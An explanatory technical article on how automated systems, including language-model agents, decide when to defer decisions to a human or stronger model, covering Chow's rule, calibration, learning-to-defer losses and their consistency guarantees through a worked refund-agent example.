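# Who Decides When an AI Defers: Separately Trained Deferral Rules and the Acting Model's Own Judgement

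## What are the two designs, and how do they differ?

Deferral, which engineers also call escalation, means that an automated system hands a decision to a person or a stronger model instead of acting on it. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. Research on deferral goes back to pattern recognition work around 1970 on when a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) should decline to answer. The question is broader for agents built on large language models, because they can make payments or delete files as well as assign labels.

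The two designs differ in how they choose which cases to hand over to an expert, which may be a human or a machine. An external deferral policy is a rule separate from the acting model, the model that does the task. The operator, the organisation that deploys the model and answers for its use, controls that rule. Under self-judged deferral, the acting model itself decides case by case whether to go ahead or ask. Many working systems combine parts of both designs, and it takes some work to see which part comes from which.

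Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads refund requests and can either issue each refund or pass the case to a clerk. A clerk's review costs the shop 5, and a wrong refund costs it 40. We assume for now that the clerk is always right.

### When a review is worth its price

Let p be the probability that a refund is the right decision on the request at hand. If the agent issues the refund, the shop loses nothing with probability p and 40 with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is 40 × (1 − p). Passing the case on costs 5 whatever the truth turns out to be. Acting is therefore cheaper when

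40 × (1 − p) < 5.

Dividing both sides by 40 gives 1 − p < 0.125, so p > 0.875. At p = 0.95 the expected loss from acting is 2, which is less than the price of a review, so the agent should pay without a review. At p = 0.80 the expected loss is 8, which is more than the price of a review, so the agent should ask the clerk.

In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow set out as the optimum rejection rule for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that the same formula holds for agents built on language models, and that no other threshold does as well when the probability estimates are accurate.

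Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 10 and 80 would give the same cutoff. The agent should pay for a review whether p is 0.90 or 0.99, because all that matters is which side of the cutoff p falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) builds on this point to develop a method that does not estimate the probabilities. If the agent could also refuse requests, and a wrongful refusal also cost 40, choosing between acting and refusing by coin toss would cost 20 on average, so the agent should never pay more than 20 for a review. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) give this condition in general form in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field.

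The threshold for acting is lower when the clerk sometimes errs, because deferring can then also lead to a mistake. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold of q minus the cost ratio for the last step of a task, where q is the probability that the expert is right. For a clerk who is right 95% of the time and a cost ratio of 0.125, the threshold is 0.825.

These calculations assume that p is known, but a real system has only an estimate. Suppose the agent's estimate is 0.10 too high on every request. It then refunds every request with a true probability above 0.775, instead of 0.875. Refunding a request with a true probability of 0.80 has an expected cost of 8, while a review would have cost 5. If the estimate is 0.10 too low, the effective cutoff rises to 0.975. A request with a true probability of 0.95 then goes to the clerk at a cost of 5, although refunding it without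 review would have cost 2 on average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that, in general, a constant bias μ lowers the effective threshold by μ, and that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

An operator who knows about a constant bias can cancel it, here by requiring a reported 0.975 from the agent whose estimates run high. Uneven errors are harder to correct, because if the agent is overconfident about electronics and underconfident about clothing, no single cutoff can be right for both. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports supporting results on remote-sensing images. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that more thresholds need more data and computation. The alternative is to correct the score itself until a single cutoff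 is enough.

### Calibration, discrimination, coverage and selective risk

Ten invented requests show what to ask of a score. Two different scores estimate, for each request, the probability that a refund is right.

| Request | Score A | Score B | Was a refund right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | yes |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | yes |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.97 | yes |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | yes |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.94 | no |
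| 6 | 0.80 | 0.93 | yes |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.91 | yes |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | yes |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | yes |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | no |

A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Score A is calibrated because it gives 0.80 every time, and a refund was right in eight of ten cases. Score B is overconfident because it averages about 0.91 when a refund was right at that same rate.

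Discrimination is how well a score ranks successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the share of bets won if one right and one wrong case are repeatedly drawn at random and the bet is always that the right one has the higher score. With score B, the right case has the higher score in 12 of the 8 × 2 = 16 possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. With score A, every pair is a tie, and a tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

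Coverage is the share of cases that the acting model handles itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses both measures to describe any system that may abstain. With the cutoff at 0.875, score B leaves the agent eight requests, and it gets one wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 12.5%. A cutoff of 0.95 leaves it four requests, and it makes no errors. The risk-coverage curve plots these pairs for every possible cutoff, showing how the error rate changes as the agent handles more requests.

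With a cutoff of 0.875, score B costs the shop 50, for one wrong refund and two reviews. Score A sends everything to the clerk, which also costs 50. Raising the cutoff on score B to 0.95 lowers the cost to 30, but no cutoff on score A costs less than 50. In practice, an operator would fit the cutoff on separate data, not on the ten cases used to evaluate it. If a score ranks cases well, an operator can correct its values by rescaling them, which leaves the AUROC unchanged, but rescaling cannot make score A rank cases well.

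When a confidence signal only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones, reducing errors means discarding many valid answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a simulation with a well-calibrated signal whose AUROC was 0.71, roughly the average in the literature it reviews. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers. The share discarded fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, well above that of any method reported for knowledge-intensive tasks. A refund agent would send the cases it could have decided correctly to the clerk and pay 5 for each.

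### Four choices behind the two designs

An external policy and a model that judges for itself differ in four choices that a designer can make separately: where the signal comes from, what makes the decision, who sets the threshold, and what is trained and when.

A rejector, the learned function that sorts cases into "act" and "defer", can use the request alone as its signal, filtering requests before they reach the acting model. This works well for requests unlike anything in the training data but badly for familiar, ambiguous ones, because, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain, the rejector would have to reproduce the acting model's mistakes without access to that model. Other rejectors use the acting model's answer, stated confidence or internal activations, or another model's verdict. The choice of signal makes a large difference. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language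 models* (2026), a scoring component trained to predict whether answers were correct reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for a second model acting as judge and 0.57 for the model's own score. On TruthfulQA, a question set that supplied only 164 answers, the intervals were too wide to rank the methods.

The system must then turn the signal into a decision. One option is a line of code that compares a score with a cutoff. It always gives the same result for the same score, and an auditor can read it. Alternatively, a second model can issue the verdict directly, or the acting model can choose to ask as its next step, in which case there may be no score to inspect.

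The designs differ in how easily an operator can adjust the threshold when prices change. Suppose the price of the clerk's time doubles, so that a review costs 10 and the best cutoff falls to 0.75. An operator who keeps the cutoff in a configuration file edits one number. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that if the rejector learned its rule together with the classifier, changing the rejection rate can require complete retraining. If an agent uses its own judgement about when to ask, the operator can put the new price in its instructions but then has to test whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Prices can also change by the hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with limited capacity, where the cost of one more deferral depends on the state of the system.

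The remaining choice is how to train the system. Joint training lets a classifier specialise in the cases it will handle. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, describe it as empirically more sample-efficient than separate training, in which each classifier learns from the full range of inputs, including many it will never receive in use. But joint training requires access to the training process and an algorithm made for the purpose. A post-hoc deferral rule, which a developer fits to a finished model, avoids both requirements. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* keeps the language model's response rule fixed and adjusts the deferral policy during use, from human feedback that arrives with a delay and depends on which cases the system deferred.

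### Where five systems fall

| System | Source of the signal | What makes the decision | Who sets the threshold | What is trained, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained rejector | An extra output of the classifier | The network: its highest output wins | The developer, through the costs in training | Classifier and rejector, together |
| Threshold on stated confidence | The acting model's own statement | Code outside the model | The operator | Nothing beyond the cutoff |
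| Probe on activations | The acting model's internal state | Code outside the model | The operator | The probe, after the model |
| Second model that approves actions | The second model | The second model, or code that reads its score | Whoever trains, instructs or configures the second model | The second model, separately |
| Agent with an "ask a human" tool | The acting model, with no explicit score | The acting model, by calling the tool | Nobody sets a number | The acting model, in its general training or with extra training on when to ask |

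The method of Mozannar and Sontag, which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* counts among the foundational formulations of learning to defer, builds the deferral rule into the model's own network. Learning to defer, the family of training methods that take the expert's accuracy into account, is better known for putting a separate rule beside the model. Mozannar and Sontag's method is formally defined with two functions, a classifier and a rejector, but in the network the rejector is one more output next to the ordinary categories. A refund classifier with the outputs "refund" and "refuse" would gain a third, "clerk", and would defer whenever that output was at least as high as the other two. Training adjusts all three together on past cases that record both the truth and the expert's decision, using a surrogate loss, a trainable stand-in for the true loss. The rejector therefore has its own training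 objective, as in an external policy, but it is part of the acting model, so the operator of the finished system has no separate rule to edit.

Stated confidence and probes mix the designs in the other direction, taking information from the acting model but keeping the deferral rule outside it. Stated confidence is part of the model's output, whereas a probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, so its signal doesn't depend on what the model reports about itself.

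Using a second model to decide when to defer comes closest to a fully external policy. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) routes an agent's actions to one of three outcomes (execute, ask or refuse) and treats work on the agent's own ability to ask as a separate line of research. An operator who uses a second model can still keep the last step in code. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, the second model only estimates whether the first model's output is trustworthy. A cutoff then determines what goes to a person, and developers tune it on held-out data to account for the consequences of errors and for reviewers' time.

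At the far end is an agent that has a tool for asking questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could call such a tool at any point in a coding or database task, and they note that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ships with one. The condition for using the tool is typically written in prose. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the tool's description reads, in part: "Use this when the task is ambiguous or you need specific details to proceed." An operator has no field in which to set a cutoff of 0.875. Training can still shape the behaviour. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions that covered the gaps in its task, and both its questions and its pass rate improved.

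Chow's arithmetic can still describe such an agent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the agent as estimating its own accuracy and comparing that estimate with an implicit threshold. They infer the threshold by giving the agent cases of known accuracy and finding the accuracy level at which it escalates half the time.

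## How is a deferral rule trained together with a model, and what is it guaranteed to do?

Chow's rule sets a cutoff on a finished probability estimate. Joint training instead fits the model and the rule for when it should hold back in a single optimisation. The method grew out of learning to reject, where training applies a fixed penalty for declining to answer, regardless of who handles the declined case.

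### A predictor and a rejector

For problems with two labels, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri's *Learning with Rejection* (2016) proposed training a predictor h and a rejector r together. The sign of h(x) gives the label. The system uses that label when r(x) is positive and rejects the case otherwise. The loss is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong one, and a fixed value c, below 0.5, for a rejection. Training searches for the pair with the lowest average loss.

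If the true probabilities were known, the second function would be unnecessary. The best rejector would reject every case where the more likely label has a probability of at most 1 − c, which is Chow's rule again. But real predictors come from a limited family, such as linear functions, and the confidence of the best predictor in that family can be a poor indicator of where it makes mistakes.

Cortes and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which a separate rejector does better than a confidence threshold. As a numerical version, suppose that inputs run from 0 to 10. Inputs above 5 are positive, inputs between 3 and 5 are negative, and inputs below 3 are equally likely to be either. The best linear predictor is h(x) = x − 5, and its confidence is the distance from 5. A threshold on that confidence can only reject a band centred on 5. The band first takes in inputs that the predictor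 gets right, and it would have to cover the whole range to include every input below 3. A separate linear rejector, r(x) = x − 3, rejects only the inputs below 3.

Cortes and colleagues compared their method, which trains a model and a rejection rule together, with a confidence-based baseline on seven small public datasets. At a rejection cost of 0.25, their method had the lower average cost on six datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on five. Some of the gain came from rejecting more cases. On a diabetes dataset, their method rejected 70% of cases and the baseline rejected 5.5%. When they adjusted the baseline's threshold so that both methods rejected equally often, the baseline still made more mistakes on the cases it answered. On a skin-detection dataset, its error rate was 13.5%, compared with 3.0% for their method.

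These experiments used small kernel models, and a large neural network can represent a wider range of functions. But a confidence threshold still works only if the network's confidence is accurate, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) note in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* that predictors are often not calibrated.

### Counting the expert's mistakes

When a model rejects a case, someone else has to decide it, and that person will be better at some cases than at others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer, which takes this into account. They optimised the combined output of one trainable model and one later decision-maker whom the developer cannot train. The training loss counts the model's mistakes on the cases it answers and the decision-maker's mistakes on the cases it passes on. Learning to reject is the special case in which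 the decision-maker does equally well on every input.

Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on the non-pigmented kind. A rejection rule would pass those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

Mozannar and Sontag extended the idea to any number of labels. Their system loss, with an optional charge c for asking, is the average over all cases of

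- 1 if the model answers and is wrong, or 0 if it answers and is right;
- 1 + c if the model defers and the expert is wrong, or c if it defers and the expert is right.

Let p be the probability of the model's best answer being right on a given input, and q the probability that the expert is right on it. Answering costs 1 − p on average and deferring costs 1 − q + c. The lowest possible average loss therefore comes from deferring whenever

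q − c ≥ p.

The Bayes-optimal rule is the best possible rule if the true probabilities are known. Under it, the model should hand a case over when the expert's probability of being right exceeds its own by at least the penalty for asking. This is the same threshold as in the earlier calculation for a clerk who sometimes errs.

Suppose the refund agent's best answer has a 0.70 chance of being right, and the clerk is right on such requests 60% of the time. Chow's rule, assuming an infallible clerk and a cost ratio of 0.125, would send this request to the clerk because 0.70 is below 0.875. But this clerk would get 40 in 100 such requests wrong and the agent only 30, so the agent should keep them even if the clerk's time is free.

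Now suppose the agent has a 0.85 chance of being right and the clerk has a 0.95 chance. If asking is free, the agent should defer, because the chance of a mistake falls from 0.15 to 0.05. If a review costs 0.125 times as much as a mistake, the agent should keep the request, because deferring costs 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175 on average, compared with 0.15 for acting. In the shop's money, acting costs 6 on average and asking costs 7.

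The probability q depends only on the model's inputs. A clerk who can also telephone the customer has information the model lacks, so the clerk may outperform the best possible classifier limited to those inputs. Training has to use a record of the clerk's past decisions to estimate where that happens.

### The softmax surrogate

The system loss counts mistakes, so a small change to a network's weights usually leaves it unchanged and gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a surrogate loss that changes smoothly. The softmax function turns the network's scores for "refund", "refuse" and "clerk" into positive shares that add up to 1. On a past request, the loss is

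−log(share of the right decision) − [1 if the clerk was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "clerk").

If the clerk was wrong, only the first term remains, and the network trains as an ordinary classifier. If the clerk was right, the terms conflict, because the two shares cannot both be close to 1.

To see where this leads, take a large group of requests that look identical to the model. A refund is right for 85% of them, a refusal is right for 15%, and the clerk is right on 95%. The average loss on the group is

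−0.85 × log(refund share) − 0.15 × log(refuse share) − 0.95 × log(clerk share).

A sum of this form is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights in front of the logarithms. The weights add up to 1.95, so the best shares are 0.85/1.95 = 0.436 for "refund", 0.077 for "refuse" and 0.487 for "clerk". The clerk's share is the highest, so the system defers. For the earlier request, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, the shares are 0.4375 for the agent's best answer and 0.375 for the clerk, so the system keeps the case.

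In general, each label's share ends up as its probability divided by 1 + q, and the share for deferring as q/(1 + q). Dividing everything by the same number doesn't change the order, so choosing the highest output gives the same action as the Bayes-optimal rule when asking carries no penalty.

Including a penalty for asking requires a more general form of the loss, which weights each action by how far its penalty falls below the highest penalty on the same example. If asking adds a penalty of 0.125, the expected penalties in the second case are 0.15 for refunding, 0.85 for refusing and 0.175 for asking the clerk. Refunding ends up with the largest share because its expected penalty is the lowest.

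### One-vs-all and the expert's accuracy

The shares above also contain an estimate of the clerk's accuracy. Dividing the clerk's share by 1 minus that share gives 0.487/0.513 = 0.95, as it should. But Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that real networks often produce impossible estimates. An infallible expert corresponds to a share of exactly 0.5, but the softmax function allows higher shares, such as 0.6, which would mean that the expert is right 150% of the time.

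They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the rest. For 39.4% of the test images, the network's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100%.

Their alternative treats every output as a separate yes-or-no question. The "refund" output is trained to predict whether a refund is right, the "refuse" output whether a refusal is right, and the "clerk" output whether the clerk is right. A logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), turns each score g separately into a number between 0 and 1. The loss adds up the errors on these questions. The system still follows the highest output. Verma and Nalisnick prove that this one-vs-all loss also leads to the Bayes-optimal rule.

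In the CIFAR-10 test, the one-vs-all estimate of the expert's accuracy was off by 3.01 percentage points on average, compared with 7.58 for the softmax estimate, which the researchers capped at 1. Across tasks such as hate-speech detection and skin-lesion diagnosis, accuracy was comparable to the softmax method's and often better. However, the label probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the researchers warn that one-vs-all classifiers might perform poorly when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

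An operator who wants to subtract a new review cost from q after training needs q to be accurate. If the review cost never changes, the better estimate may be unnecessary, because only the order of the outputs matters.

A common adjustment to the loss can also remove the theoretical guarantee. Mozannar and Sontag suggest putting a weight, α, on the label term for examples that the expert gets right. With α below 1, the classifier concentrates on the cases that the expert gets wrong. Verma and Nalisnick point out that the loss is consistent only when α is 1.

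### What the three kinds of consistency promise

A surrogate is useful only if making it small also makes the system loss small. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) sets out three ways researchers have formalised this requirement. In these definitions, H is the set of functions that the chosen kind of model can represent.

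*Bayes consistency* means that, for every data distribution, if the surrogate risk approaches its minimum over all possible functions, the deferral risk approaches its minimum too. This guarantee does not cover a search restricted to a smaller set of functions, such as linear models or networks of a fixed size.

An *H-consistency bound* applies to the restricted set H. It limits how far a model's deferral risk can be above the best in H, given how far its surrogate risk is above the best in H. For one loss in their paper, if the surrogate risk is t above the best, the deferral risk is at most √(2t) above the best. If training ends within 0.02 of the best surrogate risk, the system's error rate can still be up to √0.04 = 0.20 above the best. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 requires t to be at most 0.00005. Both sides of the bound also include a correction called the minimizability gap,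 which is the difference between the best average loss that one member of H can reach and the average loss if the best member could be chosen separately for each input. It is zero for the set of all functions but generally not for a restricted set.

*Realizable H-consistency* guarantees that if some member of H makes no mistakes together with the expert, minimising the surrogate over H also yields a system without mistakes. It gives no guarantee otherwise.

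An H-consistency bound always implies Bayes consistency. In ordinary classification it also implies realizable H-consistency, but Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) show that this fails for deferral. The softmax loss has an H-consistency bound, yet minimizing it can miss a perfect solution within H.

### Why a linear model can miss the best pair

Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, one of which the expert handles perfectly, and a classifier that can only separate cases with a straight line. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each of 100 refund requests has one feature, x, with a value from 1 to 4.

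| x | Requests | Right decision | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | refuse | right half the time |
| 2 | 20 | refund | right half the time |
| 3 | 30 | refuse | always right |
| 4 | 30 | refund | always right |

The classifier and the rejector can each use only a single cutoff on x. Suppose a developer trains the classifier first, to make as few mistakes as possible on all 100 requests. The best cutoff is 3.5, with refunds above it, and it gets the 20 requests at x = 2 wrong. The best rejector for this classifier sends everything from x = 2 upward to the clerk, who gets 10 of those 20 wrong, so the system makes 10 mistakes.

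A classifier and rejector chosen together make no mistakes. The classifier's cutoff is 1.5, which handles x = 1 and x = 2 correctly, and the rejector defers everything above 2.5 to the clerk. On its own, this classifier is worse, with 30 mistakes, but all of them are at x = 3, which the clerk handles.

Training the classifier first and then letting whichever side is more confident decide is a Bayes-consistent method. A classifier that could represent any function would learn all four rows, and the problem would disappear. This guarantee does not help a developer whose classifier has only one cutoff.

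Joint training with a Bayes-consistent loss does not guarantee a good classifier and rejector. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) built a synthetic task that a linear classifier and a linear rejector could solve without error. None of the earlier methods they tried, including the softmax and one-vs-all losses, found a good pair.

In the refund table, linear scores of 0 for "refuse", x − 1.5 for "refund" and 3x − 6.5 for "clerk" produce the perfect behaviour. At x = 3, the clerk decides correctly and the system loss is zero, but the softmax loss still penalizes giving "refuse" a low probability, because that was the correct label. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves every decision the same but raises that penalty from about 2.9 to about 25. The trouble comes from this penalty, which discourages the classifier from giving the correct label a low probability even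 on requests that it will never handle.

Mozannar and colleagues changed the loss so that, when the expert is right, it looks at the sum of the two shares:

−2 × log(share of the right decision + share of "clerk").

Either answer is now enough to make the loss small. At x = 3, the clerk's share alone can bring the loss close to zero, and scaling up the perfect scores drives the total loss to zero. Since the system loss is at most a constant times this loss, the minimiser of this loss cannot make mistakes when a perfect solution exists.

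The guarantee applies to the minimiser, which training may not reach. Mozannar and colleagues also prove that, even when a perfect linear pair of classifier and deferral rule exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Without deferral, a perfect linear classifier is easy to find if one exists. For moderately sized problems, they give an exact method that uses integer programming, with two binary variables per training example.

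The extra "clerk" output can limit which deferral rules a model can represent. Mao and colleagues (2023) give an example with points in a disc, where one straight line separates coin-toss labels from reliable ones and a second separates the two reliable labels. A linear predictor and a separate linear rejector match this exactly. A model with three linear scores abstains wherever the third score is higher than both others, and that region generally has a corner where the true one has a straight edge. Matching the straight edge takes a more complex function for the third score. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) adds that a loss written for the extra-output form cannot be applied directly to a separate predictor and rejector, because training searches a different set of functions in each form.

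### Losses that meet all three standards

Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their 2023 loss was Bayes-consistent. That same year, Mao and colleagues answered the corresponding question for learning to reject with losses that were both Bayes-consistent and realizable-consistent. In 2024, they settled the question for learning to defer. They defined a family of losses that includes Mozannar's, and proved that Mozannar's loss is Bayes-consistent when the cost of deferring is the expert's error rate. Another loss in the family, based on mean absolute error, keeps all three guarantees for any deferral cost, even when that cost includes a charge for the expert's time.

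| Loss | Bayes-consistent | H-consistency bound | Realizable H-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original learning-to-defer loss (2017) | no | no | yes |
| Softmax with a "defer" output (2020) | yes | yes | no |
| Summed shares (2023) | yes, proved in 2024 | yes, proved in 2024 | yes |
| Mean absolute error version (2024) | yes | yes | yes |

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) measured only small gains when they compared six losses on three datasets, with three runs each. System accuracy ranged from 91.60% to 92.20% on hate-speech detection, from 66.00% to 66.83% on predicting reoffending, and from 96.25% to 96.80% on photographs with human labels. The standard deviation was as high as 2.27 points on the reoffending data, so those results are too noisy to rank the losses.

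Coverage varied much more. On hate speech, the model classified 44.55% of the posts when trained with the softmax loss and 57.85% with one of the new losses, at nearly the same accuracy. With 10,000 posts a day, human moderators would read about 5,500 under the first and 4,200 under the second. Training penalized a deferral only when the expert was wrong, so it did nothing to limit the moderators' workload.

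Later work has moved to systems with several experts or several trainable models. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Mao and co-authors proved all three guarantees for deferral to several experts. Liu and colleagues study how to train several classifiers jointly with a router that picks one for each input. They prove that the excess error of the whole system is at most T(K − 1) times the excess surrogate loss, for T classifiers and K classes, which is a factor of 36 for four classifiers and ten classes. The bound implies Bayes consistency. A second result covers cascades, in which each model either answers or passes the case to a stronger one.

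A loss can have these guarantees and still train badly. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) examines the softmax loss with one "defer" output added for each expert. Every expert who is right on an example adds another term to the loss, so an example that six of eight experts get right counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Such examples tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them at the expense of the close calls between answering and deferring. One proposed fix rewards only the correct expert with the highest current score, but it pushes down the scores of the other correct experts, so a specialist who starts slightly behind may never catch up.

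Montreuil and colleagues propose a softmax for the labels and an independent yes-or-no output for each expert. In their own tests, this was the only method that stayed stable as the number of experts grew, and the only one that beat a classifier working alone on all three real datasets.

### What the guarantees assume about the world

All three kinds of consistency describe the average loss over the whole distribution of cases, as if data were unlimited. *Learning with Rejection* gives a bound for finite samples. With 95% probability, the expected loss of a trained predictor and rejector is at most their loss on the training data, plus two terms for the flexibility of the predictor and rejector families, plus √(ln 20 / 2m), where m is the number of examples. The last term alone is 0.039 for 1,000 examples and 0.012 for 10,000, and both values are larger than most of the differences between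 losses reported above.

The training data are also laborious to collect, because each example needs both the right answer and the expert's own decision. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the right answer from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the expert's decision from another radiologist outside that group, so each image needs at least four readings. Liu and colleagues note that routers can need more labelled data than classifiers, and propose a way to refine a trained router with unlabelled inputs. The refined router picks the best model for an input with high probability if the remaining uncertainty is smaller than the difference between the best and second-best choices.

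Many experiments avoid this expense by simulating the expert. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decision records were hard to obtain and evaluate. Such tests can show that a method adapts to a known pattern of mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that it would adapt to a person whose mistakes follow no simple pattern.

The theory also treats the expert as fixed. Suppose that the clerk was right on 95% of a certain kind of request during training, and the agent on 85%, and that there is no penalty for asking. If experienced staff leave and the clerk's accuracy drops to 80%, the trained rejector will keep deferring, and the error rate on those requests will be 20%, when the agent alone would have had 15%. Training doesn't account for this change because it used the old clerk's decisions. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, since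 research has found common trends in how people decide. That makes the rule less dependent on one clerk, but also less able to use what a particular clerk does well.

The guarantees also stop applying when the requests change, because they cover only the distribution that produced the training data. A new product line or a new kind of fraud creates a different distribution. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that with streaming data nobody can fix the rejection rate in advance, and describe thresholds that adjust themselves as the data change. Such a threshold can change how often the system defers, but not the learned ranking of cases.

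Finally, an average error rate doesn't show which customers the mistakes affect. A system that decides 10,000 requests with an error rate of 1% makes 100 mistakes, and all of them could be among 200 customers who write in a language that the model handles badly. Mozannar and colleagues can add a constraint that equalises the error rate across demographic groups, and another that caps the share of cases sent to the expert. Madras and colleagues add a penalty for unequal error rates to the loss. These measures protect groups that the developer has named in advance, and they also rely on averages. If the agent has a 15% chance of deciding a customer's request wrongly and a review costs 0.125, the Bayes-optimal rule leaves the request with the agent, even though the clerk would probably have caught the mistake.

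## Can a deferral rule be added to a finished model?

Most developers who build on a large pretrained model lack the access that joint training requires. A company that rents a language model over the internet receives only its answers. Even with access, retraining can be prohibitively expensive, as Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) note in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*.

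Two-stage, or post-hoc, learning to defer leaves the finished model unchanged. The developer runs the model on past cases, records where it was right and where the expert was right, and trains only the deferral rule, called the rejector, on that record.

Some developers might prefer to add a deferral rule to a finished model even if they could retrain it. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that joint training makes a system fragile, because the classifier does worst on the cases it usually defers. In the earlier refund table, the classifier trained first did better on its own than the jointly chosen one, so the shop would be better off with it on a day with no clerk.

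Their own system trains a classifier and, separately, a model that estimates each expert's chance of being right. It assigns cases at the time of use, within each expert's workload limit. It needs only one expert's decision per past case, whereas earlier consistent methods for several experts needed every expert's decision on every case. In simulated fraud reviews with nine synthetic analysts, it reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average.

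### Which guarantees survive

When the model is fixed, Bayes consistency guarantees only that minimising the surrogate loss over all possible rejectors gives the best rejector for that model, however good or bad the model is. Rayan and Tewari (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, for rejectors that hand over either single words of an output or everything after a chosen point. Like the guarantees for joint training, the result assumes unlimited data, so they add a finite-sample bound. If no single cost exceeds 1, the part of that bound that depends only on the number of examples is 0.17 for 1,000 examples and 0.054 for 10,000, at 95% confidence.

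Realizable consistency took longer to establish. *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and colleagues, 2023) proved it for experts with a constant cost, which excludes the case that matters most for deferral, where an expert costs more when it is wrong. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) covers that case. Its loss has all three guarantees for a fixed model and one expert. With more candidates, the proofs assume that at most one of them is right on any given case, which is false for an easy request that every candidate gets right. On four image datasets, the new loss improved system accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points over the 2023 loss.

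Two-stage training can miss the best pair of classifier and deferral rule, which is why the refund table still had 10 mistakes when the classifier was trained first. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* combines the bounds for the two stages into a bound for the whole system. But that bound includes the minimizability gap, a correction for restricted model families, which is large enough here to allow for the 10 mistakes.

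### When a confidence threshold is enough

The simplest post-hoc rule, a threshold on the acting model's confidence, needs no training. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examines why this rule works so well and when it fails. As in joint training, the best rule depends on both models' chances of being right, but a confidence threshold uses only the acting model's.

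Suppose the refund agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated, a call to a larger model costs 4, and a wrong decision still costs 40. A call is worth making if it raises the chance of a right decision by more than 4/40 = 0.10.

| Kind of request | Number | Agent right | Larger model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 57 (95%) | 58 (97%) |
| Complicated policy | 20 | 14 (70%) | 19 (95%) |
| Unreadable receipt | 20 | 11 (55%) | 11 (55%) |

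The larger model is better at complicated policies, but it can't read a smudged receipt any better than the agent can.

| Rule | Calls | Mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0 | 18 | 720 |
| Call when confidence is below 0.60 | 20 | 18 | 800 |
| Call when confidence is below 0.80 | 40 | 13 | 680 |
| Call for complicated policies only | 20 | 13 | 600 |

A cutoff of 0.60 is worse than never calling the larger model, because it adds 80 in cost for requests that the larger model also gets wrong. Any cutoff that sends the complicated policies to the larger model also sends the unreadable receipts, so no confidence threshold costs less than 680. Better calibration would not help, since the agent's confidence is already exact.

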